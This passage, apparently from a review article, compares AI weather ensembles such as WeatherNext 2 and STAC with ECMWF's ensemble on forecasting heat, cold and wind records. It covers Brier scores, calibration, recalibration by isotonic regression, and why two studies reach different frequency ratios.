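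STAC's better Brier score came entirely from days without a record. On the table's scale, those days contributed 5.1 to STAC's score and 11.5 to that of WeatherNext 2 with EMOS. Days with a record contributed 16.1 to STAC's score and 12.2 to the other. Someone who looked only at observed records would therefore choose WeatherNext 2 with EMOS, because it gave those records higher probabilities. But it also gave too much probability to records that did not occur.

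Wang and colleagues then used isotonic regression, fitted only to earlier cases, to recalibrate the record probabilities from WeatherNext 2 with EMOS. The system's Brier score improved from 23.8 to 21.0, about the same as STAC's, and its ratio fell to 0.97. The two systems therefore differed at this threshold largely in calibration, which a simple correction could fix. But that correction applies to a single event threshold and doesn't give a new temperature distribution.

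At eight to ten days ahead, STAC still predicted about the right number of records, with a ratio of 1.09 compared with 2.73 for WeatherNext 2 with EMOS, but its AUC was lower, at 0.889 compared with 0.965. Its probabilities for records were realistic on average, but they identified the places and days at risk less well. Wang and colleagues used the ensemble mean to rank cases with equal probabilities, so ties among forecasts of zero don't explain the AUC gap. Recalibration would hardly narrow that gap, so a user who can recalibrate might prefer WeatherNext 2 at this range, while one who has to use the probabilities as issued might prefer STAC.

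### Why two studies disagree about the raw ensembles

Wessel and colleagues found that ECMWF's raw ensemble predicted too few heat records and that WeatherNext 2 predicted about the right number. Wang and colleagues found nearly the reverse. Part of the confusion arises because Wessel and colleagues divide observed records by forecast ones, while Wang and colleagues do the opposite. The table gives both results as forecast records divided by observed ones.

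| | Wessel and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | Operational analysis | ERA5 |
| Event | Above the record for that month and hour | Daily maximum above the record for that month |
| Grid | 0.25° | 1.5° |
| Lead time | 72 hours | Days 1 to 7 |
| ECMWF ensemble, raw | 0.68 | 1.09 |
| WeatherNext 2, raw | 1.03 | 0.37 |
| ECMWF ensemble with EMOS | 1.39 | 2.81 |

The studies still disagree after the conversion. The reference data are a likely reason for WeatherNext 2's low ratio in the November study. The model learned to reproduce the operational analysis. Van Velthoven and colleagues found that the highest monthly temperatures over tropical land are typically about one standard deviation cooler in that analysis than in ERA5. Even a forecast that matched the operational analysis perfectly would therefore rarely exceed an ERA5 record there, and verification against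 ERA5 would count it as missing records.

The definition of the event probably matters more for ECMWF's ensemble. Hourly records include unusually warm nights, and a 72-hour forecast started at midnight UTC is verified when it is night over most of the world's land. Wessel and colleagues found that ECMWF's ensemble was much better calibrated by day than by night. A daily maximum usually occurs during the day, so Wang and colleagues' definition leaves out many of the cases in which the ensemble underpredicts.

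Neither paper reports how the ratio changes when only one of these choices changes, so we can't tell how much each contributes. The coarser grid may also affect the ratio by averaging out local peaks. In both studies, EMOS with a normal distribution makes ECMWF's ensemble predict too many records.

### What the evidence settles

For heat in 2022, the evidence favours the best AI ensembles over the ensemble ECMWF ran that year. WeatherNext 2 had a better Brier score for records, both at weather stations and against the operational analysis. At 72 hours, the improvement was 10% at stations and 24% against the analysis, so part of the larger figure may come from WeatherNext 2 having learned to match that analysis. ECMWF has since increased its ensemble's resolution, and these results don't show how the current version would compare.

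The results for wind are still inconclusive. The AI ensembles differ widely, and some lose their advantage for the most extreme winds at long lead times. Van Velthoven and colleagues also used instantaneous winds on a 1.5° grid, which leaves out the local gusts that cause much of the damage.

The April finding that deterministic AI models predict too few records still holds. Biegert and colleagues reproduced it for all three kinds of record, with frequency biases as low as 0.10 for cold and 0.15 for wind. But it doesn't show that AI models in general can't extrapolate to unprecedented weather. The ensemble results don't prove that they can, either, because a record temperature in one place may be common elsewhere in the training data. A more direct test, which Wessel and colleagues recommend, is to remove extreme events from the training data, retrain the model and check whether it can still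 forecast them.
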